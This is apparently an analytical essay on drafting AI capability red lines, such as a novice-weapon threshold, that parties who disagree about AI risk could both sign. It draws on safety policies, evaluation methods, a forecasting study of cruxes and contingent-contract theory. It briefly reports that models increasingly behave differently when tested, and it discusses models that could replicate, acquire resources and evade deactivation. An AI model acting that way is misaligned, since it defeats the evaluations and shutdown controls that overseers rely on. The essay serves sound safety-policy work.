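# Designing AI capability red lines that people who disagree about the risk would both accept

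## What a capability red line is and why opponents might both sign one

A capability red line is a rule that requires a particular response once an AI system can do a particular thing. The companies that build the most capable AI systems began publishing such rules in 2023. The idea interests negotiators because people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can, at least on paper, agree on what should happen if a particular danger appears. In that disagreement, the concerned party thinks severe harm from AI is likely, and the sceptical party thinks it is unlikely.

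### The parts of a line

One possible red line is AI that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop such rules in 2023, worked through a similar one in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute.

The line starts with a trigger, the observable condition that brings the rule into force. Karnofsky's trigger is a model whose back-and-forth advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. According to the notes to the primer, "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent, and the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Karnofsky leaves "catastrophic" open and offers the toll of Covid-19 as one reference point.

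Once a model can do this, the developer must put two mitigations in place. It may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from extracting the advice. It must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. The first mitigation depends on the second, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. If the developer cannot manage both, it must not deploy or even store the model until it can. Karnofsky takes this to mean pausing further development when the warning signs appear.

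| Part | What it settles | In the novice-weapon line |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What the system must be able to do | Give a novice a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon |
| Test | How anyone finds out | Experiments and question sets that show how close a model has come |
| Mitigation | What the developer must then have in place | Safeguards that hold against a determined user, and weights that terrorists cannot steal |
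| Decider | Whose ruling counts | Left open |
| Consequence of failure | What follows if the mitigation is not ready | No deployment, no storage, and probably a pause in development |

The fourth row has a gap because the example names no adjudicator, meaning a person or body whose ruling decides whether the trigger has fired. Karnofsky notes that some companies bring in their boards and intend to commission outside audits, and hopes that auditors and regulators will take over in time. A company writing a rule for itself can manage without an adjudicator, but two parties who distrust each other's judgement probably need one.

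Several companies have since drawn this line, in different places. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts it at AI that can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts it at AI that can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. On a literal reading, a model that could coach someone through making an agent, but not through dispersing it, would cross OpenAI's line but not Anthropic's. OpenAI also specifies a baseline for measuring uplift (how much a model improves a person's success at a harmful task beyond what other available help would), while Anthropic's sentence does not.

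### What a capability evaluation can show

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it, which may be well beyond what it does for an ordinary user. Karnofsky ranks the options for the novice-weapon line from most informative to most practical. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would recruit determined people without expertise, give some of them the AI model along with textbooks and a search engine, withhold the model from the rest, and count how many in each group built and released a weapon. A laboratory could instead set tasks that pose similar difficulties with a harmless pathogen, though this is slow and expensive. Researchers could also have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat. This wouldn't test an actual model, but researchers could use the transcripts to learn which steps novices fail at and to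 write questions for quicker tests.

The cheapest way to test whether a model could advise on chemical or biological weapons, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is to ask it questions about chemistry and biology. These questions are deliberately easier than advising on a weapon, so a model that cannot answer them is unlikely to be a competent weapons adviser, but answering them all does not show that a model is one.

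Models are now capable enough for such rules to take effect. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models in 2025, either because a model had triggered an early-warning test or because they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. In the second case, the rule applied because the developers could not show that the model was safe, even though no one had demonstrated a danger.

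Tests can err in two ways. A miss occurs when the dangerous capability is present but the trigger does not fire, perhaps because the testers prompted the model badly or gave it too few tools. Bengio and colleagues add a newer cause: models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested. A false alarm occurs when the trigger fires without the capability, for instance because the model memorised similar problems during training. To reduce misses, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, which would require the mitigation once tests suggest the capability is near. A buffer also causes more false alarms, and the concerned and sceptical parties will disagree about how many to accept in exchange for fewer misses.

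### Where companies keep their lines

Most existing red lines are in frontier safety policies, where developers set capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, compares twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve cover deployment safeguards, accountability and a procedure for updating the policy, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Fewer include the more demanding parts. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, without which a reassuring result means little.

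A policy can meet most of these criteria and still leave a red line incomplete. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 framework gave no details of its capability tests and had not yet specified the responses to its upper, "Critical" thresholds. Bengio and colleagues also found few external assessments of whether developers comply with their own policies, and no standardised audits. METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers how they define and assess capability thresholds.

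### Three neighbouring kinds of rule

People use "red line" loosely. Bengio and colleagues, for example, apply it to boundaries on capabilities, impacts or types of use. The narrower sense used here excludes some rules that look similar but work differently in a negotiation.

A limit on computing power is based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known figures. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and US Executive Order 14110 set reporting thresholds at 10^26. Computing power is a measurable proxy for what the parties care about. Developers know the figure before training ends, and it leaves little to argue about. But it does not show whether a model could coach a novice, and it is becoming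 a weaker proxy, since Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

A ban on a use restricts what people do with a model, regardless of what the model can do. For example, a company's terms of service may forbid weapons work even on a model too weak to help with it. The ban places no new obligations on the developer when a stronger model arrives, and the people it is most important to stop are the least likely to obey it.

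The third neighbour, a threshold of expected harm, is the easiest to confuse with a capability line and the worst suited to parties who disagree. It caps the probability of a harm, or that probability multiplied by the damage. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit thresholds of this kind, while frontier safety policies, as Bengio and colleagues observe, typically do not. Suppose both parties agree that no release may raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than 1 in 10,000. From identical test results, the concerned party estimates an increase of 1 in 1,000 and the sceptical party 1 in a million. They still have the disagreement the rule was meant to avoid, whereas under a capability line they would only need to agree on what the model did.

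In practice, capability red lines are not fully separate from estimates of harm. Google DeepMind's version of the novice-weapon line, as METR quotes it, applies to a model that gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift resulting in additional "expected harm at severe scale". A sceptic could accept every test result but deny that the model had crossed the line, because they doubt that any attack would follow. The parties also rely on estimates of harm when they choose where to put any line. Karnofsky concedes that whether a commitment is wise depends on the specifics of the risk.

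### The argument that both sides should want one

In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, made the first sustained public case for such an agreement in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. The title is an early name for frontier safety policies, a name Anthropic still uses for its own policy. METR was addressing both people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and want something like a moratorium, and people who think it is too early to worry and want to keep building. A developer that ties further scaling to the results of concrete tests should stop if the dangerous capabilities the first group fears appear, and continue uninterrupted if, as the second group expects, they don't.

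METR made all this conditional on the evaluations being "sufficiently accurate". The concerned party needs few misses, because a miss certifies a dangerous model as safe and lets development continue. The sceptical party needs few false alarms, because each one halts useful work unnecessarily. METR acknowledged that the science was very new and that nobody could be assured of metrics that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

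METR originally described such policies as "a pragmatic middle ground" between the two camps. It revised the page on 26 October 2023 after feedback from readers and changed the heading to "Broad appeal". METR explains in a note that some readers worried the page might seem to present these policies as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could achieve one globally and reliably. METR also weakened its claim that adopting a policy signals that a developer "will in fact" identify when scaling is too dangerous. In the revised version, adoption ideally signals how likely the developer is to do so.

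The new heading is the better description, because a conditional rule gives each side what it wants in a different future instead of splitting the difference. Someone who wants development to stop today gets nothing today, and has reason to refuse if signing would use up the political will for a moratorium. Such a person will sign only if the alternative to an agreement is development with no red line at all. METR used that alternative, "business as usual", as the baseline for its comparison.

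Karnofsky's 2024 primer turned the idea into a general formula, the if-then commitment: if an AI model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development, if it has to, until they are. Karnofsky is also more explicit about why the two camps might agree. People who expect the capability soon will expect the commitment to produce important safeguards soon. People who expect it late or never will expect to pay for little beyond running the tests. Each side signs on its own forecast, and neither has to persuade the other. (Whether the sums work out for both depends on the costs and probabilities, which need their own arithmetic.)

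Karnofsky sets out limits to the formula. It suits harms that arrive as a few discrete catastrophes and can be prevented in advance, but it is poorly suited to small harms that accumulate slowly. The framework is unlikely to be conservative enough for some people who think the risk is huge and imminent, because no test will ever fully rule out a dangerous capability. At the other end of the debate, some people reject weighing a technology's costs and benefits ahead of time at all. To deal with rivals who never signed, both Karnofsky and METR would let a developer include an escape clause, a provision for setting the commitment aside when less careful competitors are pressing ahead. METR would require a company that invokes the clause to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its scaling is no longer safe.

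Karnofsky worked with METR on the original case, so the two texts are closer to one argument than to two independent ones. That argument is about what each camp ought to find attractive. Whether a sceptic will honour the deal is a separate question, because the sceptic signed expecting that the trigger would not be met for a long time, and the mitigation is required just when that expectation proves wrong.

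In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 percent. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold because, given suitable tools and access, it could discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, all without human guidance. OpenAI accepted that this called for stronger safeguards, so the red line did prompt a response, though OpenAI was rewriting the rule that required one.

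The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026, which was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), keeps the novice-weapon threshold. In it, however, the company says it cannot commit unilaterally to the mitigations it recommends for the whole industry. Yet on 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace. Developers will therefore sometimes make real sacrifices for safety, but they will also rewrite their commitments as they see what sacrifices those commitments require. Which features make a red line acceptable to both sides when they sign it, and which make it fail when it is applied to a real model?

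## Finding out what the parties disagree about

Two people who disagree about AI risk may differ on any of five questions: whether and when a capability will arrive, whether it would cause harm, whether the proposed mitigation would work, what it would cost, and how much risk is tolerable. A capability trigger can settle only the first by itself, so a drafter needs to know early which questions divide the parties.

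### Five disagreements under one name

Suppose, in the case of the novice-weapon line, that the concerned party expects a model that can coach a novice within a year, and the sceptical party doesn't expect one for twenty years. If both trust the test, the results for each new model will show who was right.

If a model passes, the sceptic may still doubt that any attack would follow, because the result is not evidence about how many people would spend six months in a makeshift laboratory to kill thousands.

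The parties might agree about the harm but disagree about whether the mitigation works. Suppose the developer trains the model to refuse requests for harmful advice. The concerned party thinks a patient user will get the advice anyway, while the sceptic thinks the refusals will hold. Settling this requires someone to attack the safeguards, which is a different experiment from testing what the model knows.

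The parties may also disagree about how much a safeguard would hinder legitimate work. A filter that blocks weapons advice will also block some legitimate biology. One party may consider this a nuisance, while the other may expect it to set back vaccine research. Neither would have a reason to change that estimate if tests proved that the model can coach a novice.

Finally, the parties might agree on every number, including that releasing the model with its safeguards adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a mass-casualty attack, but disagree about whether the medical benefits justify that risk. This is a disagreement about values, so no test of the model will resolve it.

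The parties can still settle the last four questions for practical purposes by agreeing on the mitigation when they sign. Otherwise, they will have the same argument again when the trigger is met.

### An eight-week attempt to change minds

The most detailed evidence on what divides the two camps comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which specialists and generalist forecasters estimated threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some readers suspected that the generalists had never properly understood the case for concern, so the institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much closer contact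 between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this second project.

The project had 22 participants, eleven sceptical of AI risk and eleven concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding forecasting records, and two were domain experts. All eleven had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped to find them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, argued on a forum, and met an opponent by video every two weeks. In these meetings, each had to summarise the other's view.

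The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 percent to 20, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12. Little of this slight convergence came from the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to how policymakers and the public were responding to AI that spring.

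The participants also hunted for cruxes, near-term forecasting questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. Together with the researchers they came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into 33 quick questions, which took about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour. For each question a participant gave the probability of a "yes", and then the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The estimate for a "no" follows from these and the participant's overall estimate:

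P(catastrophe | no) = [P(catastrophe) − P(yes) × P(catastrophe | yes)] ÷ [1 − P(yes)]

Rosenberg and colleagues then scored each question in two ways. A question's "value of information" is how far its answer should move one person's estimate, on average, given how likely that person thinks each answer is. Its "value of discrimination" is how far the answer should narrow the gap between two people's estimates. This score is negative if the answer should, on average, widen that gap.

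The question that narrowed the gap most was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030, after testing for dangerous capabilities, that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The runner-up was best for seven.

The median pair's forecasts are awkward for red lines, because a "yes" would widen their disagreement. The sceptic in that pair put the risk at 0.20 percent and the concerned participant at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the answer were "no", the concerned participant would drop to 19.4 percent, the sceptic would hardly move, and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. If it were "yes", the concerned participant would rise to 30.5 percent and the sceptic only to 0.22 percent, so the gap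 would grow to about 30.3 points. The two put the chance of a "yes" at 31.5 and 15 percent, which Rosenberg and colleagues combine into 22.17 percent by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Weighted by that figure, the two gaps average about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. On the logarithmic scale the researchers use, the gap narrows by 5.35 percent, which they give as about 1.2 points.

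Answering the best question anyone found would reduce the disagreement by about a twentieth, and mainly if the dangerous capability failed to appear. A red line takes effect when the capability does appear, and this pair would then disagree more than when they started.

The table gives the group medians for that question and five others. (Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person.)

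| Question, resolving by 2030 | Chance of "yes": concerned / sceptical | Concerned group's risk estimate: if yes / if no | Sceptical group's risk estimate: if yes / if no | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that models can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.78% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 5.35% |
| An AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% / 2% | 30% / 20.71% | 0.21% / 0.10% | 1.58% |
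| The computing power needed for a leading result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23.06% | 0.30% / 0.10% | 1.43% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.09% |
| International agreements enforce a pause of six months or more | 5% / 3% | 9% / 21.75% | 0.09% / 0.10% | −1.48% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.39% | 0.10% / 0.10% | −10.33% |

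The first three rows are the most promising candidates for triggers, because each describes something that a sceptic doesn't expect and would find alarming. If evaluators found the capabilities in the first row, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, though it would still be far below the concerned group's. The concerned participants disagreed about what a "yes" on that row would mean. Some thought it meant that danger was closer, and others were reassured that evaluators had caught the capabilities in time.

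Economic growth is a poor trigger for these parties because it would not change either group's median estimate. A trigger that depends on what alignment researchers think is worse. Their views would be among the most persuasive evidence for the concerned side, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimate whatever the researchers concluded. If a panel of alignment researchers decided whether the line had been crossed, most of these sceptics would be asked to accept a decision that they don't regard as evidence.

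The pause row looks like a disagreement about mitigation, because the concerned median falls by more than half if there is a pause and the sceptical median barely changes. This reading needs some caution, since participants mostly considered what sort of world would adopt a pause as well as what the pause would do.

### Why neither side moved much

At the end of the project, each group could summarise the other's best arguments in terms close to those the other side used, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason they still disagreed. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it above 1 percent, so no question could have had a large expected effect on the median sceptic.

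The forecasts suggest that both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median year of 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among concerned participants. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute this gap to differing views on how long AI would take to far exceed people at everything relevant, how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Most of these disagreements fall under the second and third of the five questions, harm and mitigation, where a capability trigger is of no direct use.

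The disagreement rested on different habits of reasoning. The sceptics thought many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned participants thought many things would all have to go right for it to survive, and both groups multiplied small probabilities together. For each side, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Researchers in other fields do not change their minds easily either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

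A deal is still possible, because people who think the risk is low may still be unwilling to accept it. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. Sceptics like these might well sign a red line, even though their forecasts alone would suggest they had no reason to.

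The gap also depends heavily on the type of harm. The median estimate of the chance that AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 was 12 percent among the concerned group and 0.02 percent among the sceptics. The sceptics were more worried about people misusing AI in ways that cause a large fall in human well-being, with a median of 4 percent against the concerned group's 2 percent. Because the parties are much closer on misuse, a red line about it may be the better one to negotiate first.

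The study involved only 22 hand-picked people, in 2023, and nobody knows whether people are good at conditional forecasts of this kind. One result suggests they aren't. A question about two AI-caused disasters, the second deadlier than the first, came in both a quick and a slow version. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37 percent after ten minutes' thought and 17 percent after an hour's, so the same event raised their concern in the quick version and lowered it in the slow one. I would trust the broad pattern of which questions changed whose estimates, but not the exact figures.

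### The same benchmark, read two ways

In 2025 two better-known camps made a similar attempt to locate their disagreement. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Members of both camps spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term. To their surprise, they found none, and that November they described what they agreed on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

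The most important agreement for red lines is about strong AGI, which both camps define as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, including learning and adapting to new situations, but faster and cheaper. Both accept that if someone builds and deploys it within the decade, the result will not be normal, and Kapoor and Narayanan say their own framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. Both camps also think that rapid improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if it happened in secret. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and that independent auditors should test frontier models during and at the end of training.

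This disagreement is easier to design a red line for than the one in the forecasting study. The two camps largely agree that strong AGI would be a serious matter if it arrived soon, but they disagree about whether it will. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a company can create it in a laboratory, because they think it will take slow feedback from the real world. At the time of the essay, the three authors from the other camp had median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A conditional rule is most likely to succeed with parties like these, provided they can agree on how to tell that the capability has arrived.

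Both camps thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. They disagree about how much such scores would show. Kapoor and Narayanan think these tests have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure the ability they are supposed to measure. A system might resolve software problems on a benchmark at a superhuman level and still be unable to replace a software engineer. The other camp agrees that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller, and treats some tests of AI research tasks as important evidence of how close automation is.

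If a trigger is set at a score on one of those tests and a model reaches it, the concerned party can say that the capability has arrived, and the sceptical party can reply that the model has only passed a test. Both would be consistent with what they said in 2025. The trigger settles whether the capability has arrived only if both sides have agreed in advance that passing the test amounts to having it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and this gives a drafter something firmer to work with.

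### Where the two camps stood by November 2026

The *AI 2027* group first lengthened its timelines and then shortened them. Early in 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75 percent. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) reported faster progress than the group had expected, and Kokotajlo had moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

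The group's forecasts had relied on METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that a model can complete. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded to the critics of benchmarks in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses", among them that nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to full automation. They turned to estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and to revenue.

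The large change came on 10 November, after METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

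The other camp restated its own position on the same day. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and think that adapting to them will take dramatic institutional change. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it, hoping for an early warning. But they still think that human and organisational change will set the pace, and they see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones.

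Those who see a wide gap between AI agents and human researchers have some evidence for it. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reports that in initial open-ended trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. The researchers who had written the two human papers on the same questions gave the AI versions two and one out of six. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a similar result from October. AI agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently devised, and the best attempt achieved 15 percent of its gains.

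These results do not contradict METR's estimate, because METR was judging how fast a company moves when people and AI work together, while the other trials tested whether AI could carry out a research project alone. AI can speed up a laboratory substantially before it can run one. "AI that automates AI research" could mean either, so the parties would already dispute a red line that used the phrase without specifying which meaning it intended.

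The two camps disagree more about the near term than they did when the joint essay was written. In 2025 both thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Now one camp expects AI to take over AI research next year, while the other has looked for that ability and not yet found it. Both are already watching for it, so they should soon be able to check whether the first camp's prediction was right.

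The two parties disagree much more about how to respond. Lifland and colleagues want to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally across the industry and then by international agreement. Kapoor and colleagues want to make society's resilience central, and they criticise people who treat slowing AI as the main way to stay safe. A drafter would probably find it easier to get these two parties to agree on a trigger than on a mitigation.

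### What to ask each side before drafting

A drafter can learn most of this by interviewing the parties separately about one named capability and one proposed mitigation. The last column lists answers that should lead the drafter to try something other than a capability line.

| Disagreement | Question for each side | Answers that show the line cannot help |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | What demonstration would convince you that the capability exists, and how likely is it in the next three years? | "No test would convince me", or "no test would reassure me" |
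| Harm | If that demonstration happened tomorrow, how would your estimate of the harm change? | "It wouldn't, and I see no reason to guard against being wrong" |
| Mitigation | How much of the harm would this mitigation prevent? | "None of it", or "only stopping today would help" |
| Cost | Once the trigger fires, what would you give up, and for how long? | "Nothing" |
| Tolerance | With the mitigation in place, how much risk would you accept for the benefits? | "None whatever", or "as much as there turns out to be" |

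A conditional agreement is most promising when both parties, interviewed separately, name the same demonstration, give it very different odds, and say they would make a substantial sacrifice if it happened, because the agreement can then build on their different forecasts. If they disagree about harm, another capability may work better, perhaps one closer to misuse. If they disagree about mitigation, they could test the safeguard before they argue about the trigger. An absolute position on how much risk is tolerable is the hardest to deal with, because no evidence about the model is relevant to it.

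Two practices from the forecasting study are worth copying. Each side should answer both for itself and as it thinks the other side would, since a wrong guess points to a misunderstanding that a conversation might clear up. Each side should also have an hour for the harm question, given what happened to the ten-minute answers about AI-caused disasters.

Even careful answers are only people's predictions about themselves. Concerned participants in the 2023 study often expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, but within weeks several had changed them because of policymakers' attention to AI. A sceptic who promises to take a demonstration seriously may be just as wrong about how they will react, so it is safer to write down what the sceptic will do than to rely on what they expect to believe.

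## When a conditional agreement beats arguing about the forecast

A contingent contract fixes what each party will do if an uncertain event happens, regardless of what either expects. Companies use one when they tie a chief executive's pay to the share price. Moffitt's *Contingent Agreements* (2004) is subtitled "Agreeing to Disagree About the Future". A capability red line is a contingent contract in which the uncertain event is a test result and the promised action is a mitigation.

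### Why more argument rarely helps

*Truth 32. Contingent agreements*, a chapter of the handbook *The Truth About Negotiations*, says that experts or research can settle some disputes, and that contingent contracts suit the rest, where no relevant data exist or the parties disagree about what the data mean. Research can settle whether today's models can answer a given set of virology questions, so the parties should just run the test. A contingent contract suits a dispute about how many people would die if a much stronger model were widely available, because research can't settle it.

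Negotiation research gives some reasons to expect debate to fail on questions like that. *A Decision-Making Perspective to Negotiation* (Tsay and Bazerman, 2009) reviews 25 years of this research. Negotiators are overconfident that they will get the outcomes they want. In one class of business students, 68 percent predicted that their results would be in the top quarter. People also judge fairness in their own favour, and the more they do so, the more likely talks are to end without a deal. Giving both sides more neutral information made this bias worse in a 1992 study by Thompson and Loewenstein, where participants who received more of it made more extreme estimates of a fair outcome. Participants also remembered the facts that favoured them better than those that didn't.

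Those participants were arguing about what was fair, not about a technology's future, so the result may not apply to AI. But it is consistent with the eight-week forecasting project, in which long debate barely changed either group's views.

A conditional deal is still subject to some of these biases. Tsay and Bazerman also describe negotiators who value a concession less once their opponent has made it. A concerned party may therefore distrust a trigger because a sceptic proposed it. A drafter who has interviewed the parties separately can avoid some of this distrust by proposing the trigger without speaking for either side.

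### Where the gain comes from

*PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation exercises for testing language models, includes a simple example of a deal that depends on disagreement. An inventor licenses an invention to a firm, which can seek regulatory approval for it. Approval would make the invention far more profitable, but only the inventor is optimistic about getting it. They bargain over an upfront payment and a bonus that the firm owes only if regulators approve.

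Suppose the firm thinks approval has a 20 percent chance and the inventor thinks 70. The firm would expect a $100,000 bonus to cost it $20,000 on average, while the inventor would expect it to be worth $70,000. If the inventor takes the bonus and accepts $45,000 less up front, each expects to be $25,000 better off, even though neither has persuaded the other. If one did persuade the other, this gain would disappear, because a bonus between two people with the same forecast can only move money from one to the other.

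They can't both be right. If regulators approve, the firm ends up $55,000 worse off than without the swap, and if they refuse, the inventor ends up $45,000 worse off. Stout makes this point about financial markets in *Risk, Speculation, and OTC Derivatives*. When traders deal with each other because their expectations differ, Stout argues, their returns fall and their risks rise, even though people often defend speculation as a way to reduce risk.

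This objection is weaker against a red line, because the parties are not paying each other. If the capability appears and the mitigation's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, both parties gain from it, including the one who forecast badly. Their forecasts matter because they lead the concerned party to prefer mitigating today and the sceptic to prefer doing nothing, so a rule that takes effect only when the evidence appears may be the only thing they can both accept.

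When the two sides negotiate the terms, they are again betting on their forecasts. A sceptic who thinks the trigger will almost never fire expects to give up little by agreeing to a severe mitigation, and can ask for something in return. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) proves a theorem about how far this kind of trade should go when a machine acts over time for several people with different beliefs. The machine's policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs. For its policy to be Pareto-optimal, the machine has to evaluate each person's prospects using that person's beliefs, updated on what the machine has observed. It also has to adjust each person's priority as evidence comes in, in proportion to how well that person predicted it.

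Suppose the concerned party gave a 60 percent chance that the capability would appear, the sceptic gave 5 percent, and their interests initially counted equally. If the capability appears, the concerned party's interests should count for twelve times as much as the sceptic's. If it doesn't, the sceptic's should count for about 2.4 times as much.

A red line usually sets out what happens if the trigger fires, but not what happens if it doesn't. The theorem in *Servant of Many Masters* suggests that the sceptic should also gain something if the capability fails to appear by an agreed date, such as less frequent testing or the end of a precaution that both sides had accepted for the time being. *Servant of Many Masters* proposes that contracts between people with different beliefs might appeal more to both if the bets in them were explicit, provided the parties are still willing to uphold the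 contract after the bets are settled. Maintaining that willingness is the main difficulty for agreements about AI.

### What such a contract needs

*Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, lists benefits of contingent contracts described by Lawrence Susskind of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He argues that the parties can live with their different predictions, share the risk, and avoid a lawsuit because the contract already covers unexpected outcomes. In one example, a builder promises to finish an extension in two months, but the homeowner doubts it. The owner proposes a 5 percent bonus for finishing on time and a 5 percent penalty for finishing late. An honest builder should be happy to accept, so the offer also helps to expose a dishonest one.

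Eliaz and Spiegler's *Speculative Contracts* similarly treats contracts whose terms depend on later actions as bets between people who started with different beliefs, perhaps because one of them is too optimistic. An employer who offers a worker either a fixed wage or a share of the profits can learn from the choice how optimistic the worker is. By the same reasoning, a developer who publicly says that a capability is twenty years away should expect to give up little by signing a strict red line, so the concerned party could learn something from a refusal. But a refusal is weak evidence of bad faith, because a sincere sceptic has good reason to turn down a red line with an unreliable test, as the arithmetic below shows.

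For the bet to work, both parties must be able to tell who won. A reader who commented on the Program on Negotiation's article had charged a builder $250 for each day of delay on a nursery. The contract included exact plans, and an independent inspector decided whether the room was complete. It is harder to judge whether an AI has crossed the novice-weapon line than whether a room is finished, so the parties have to agree in advance which test will count.

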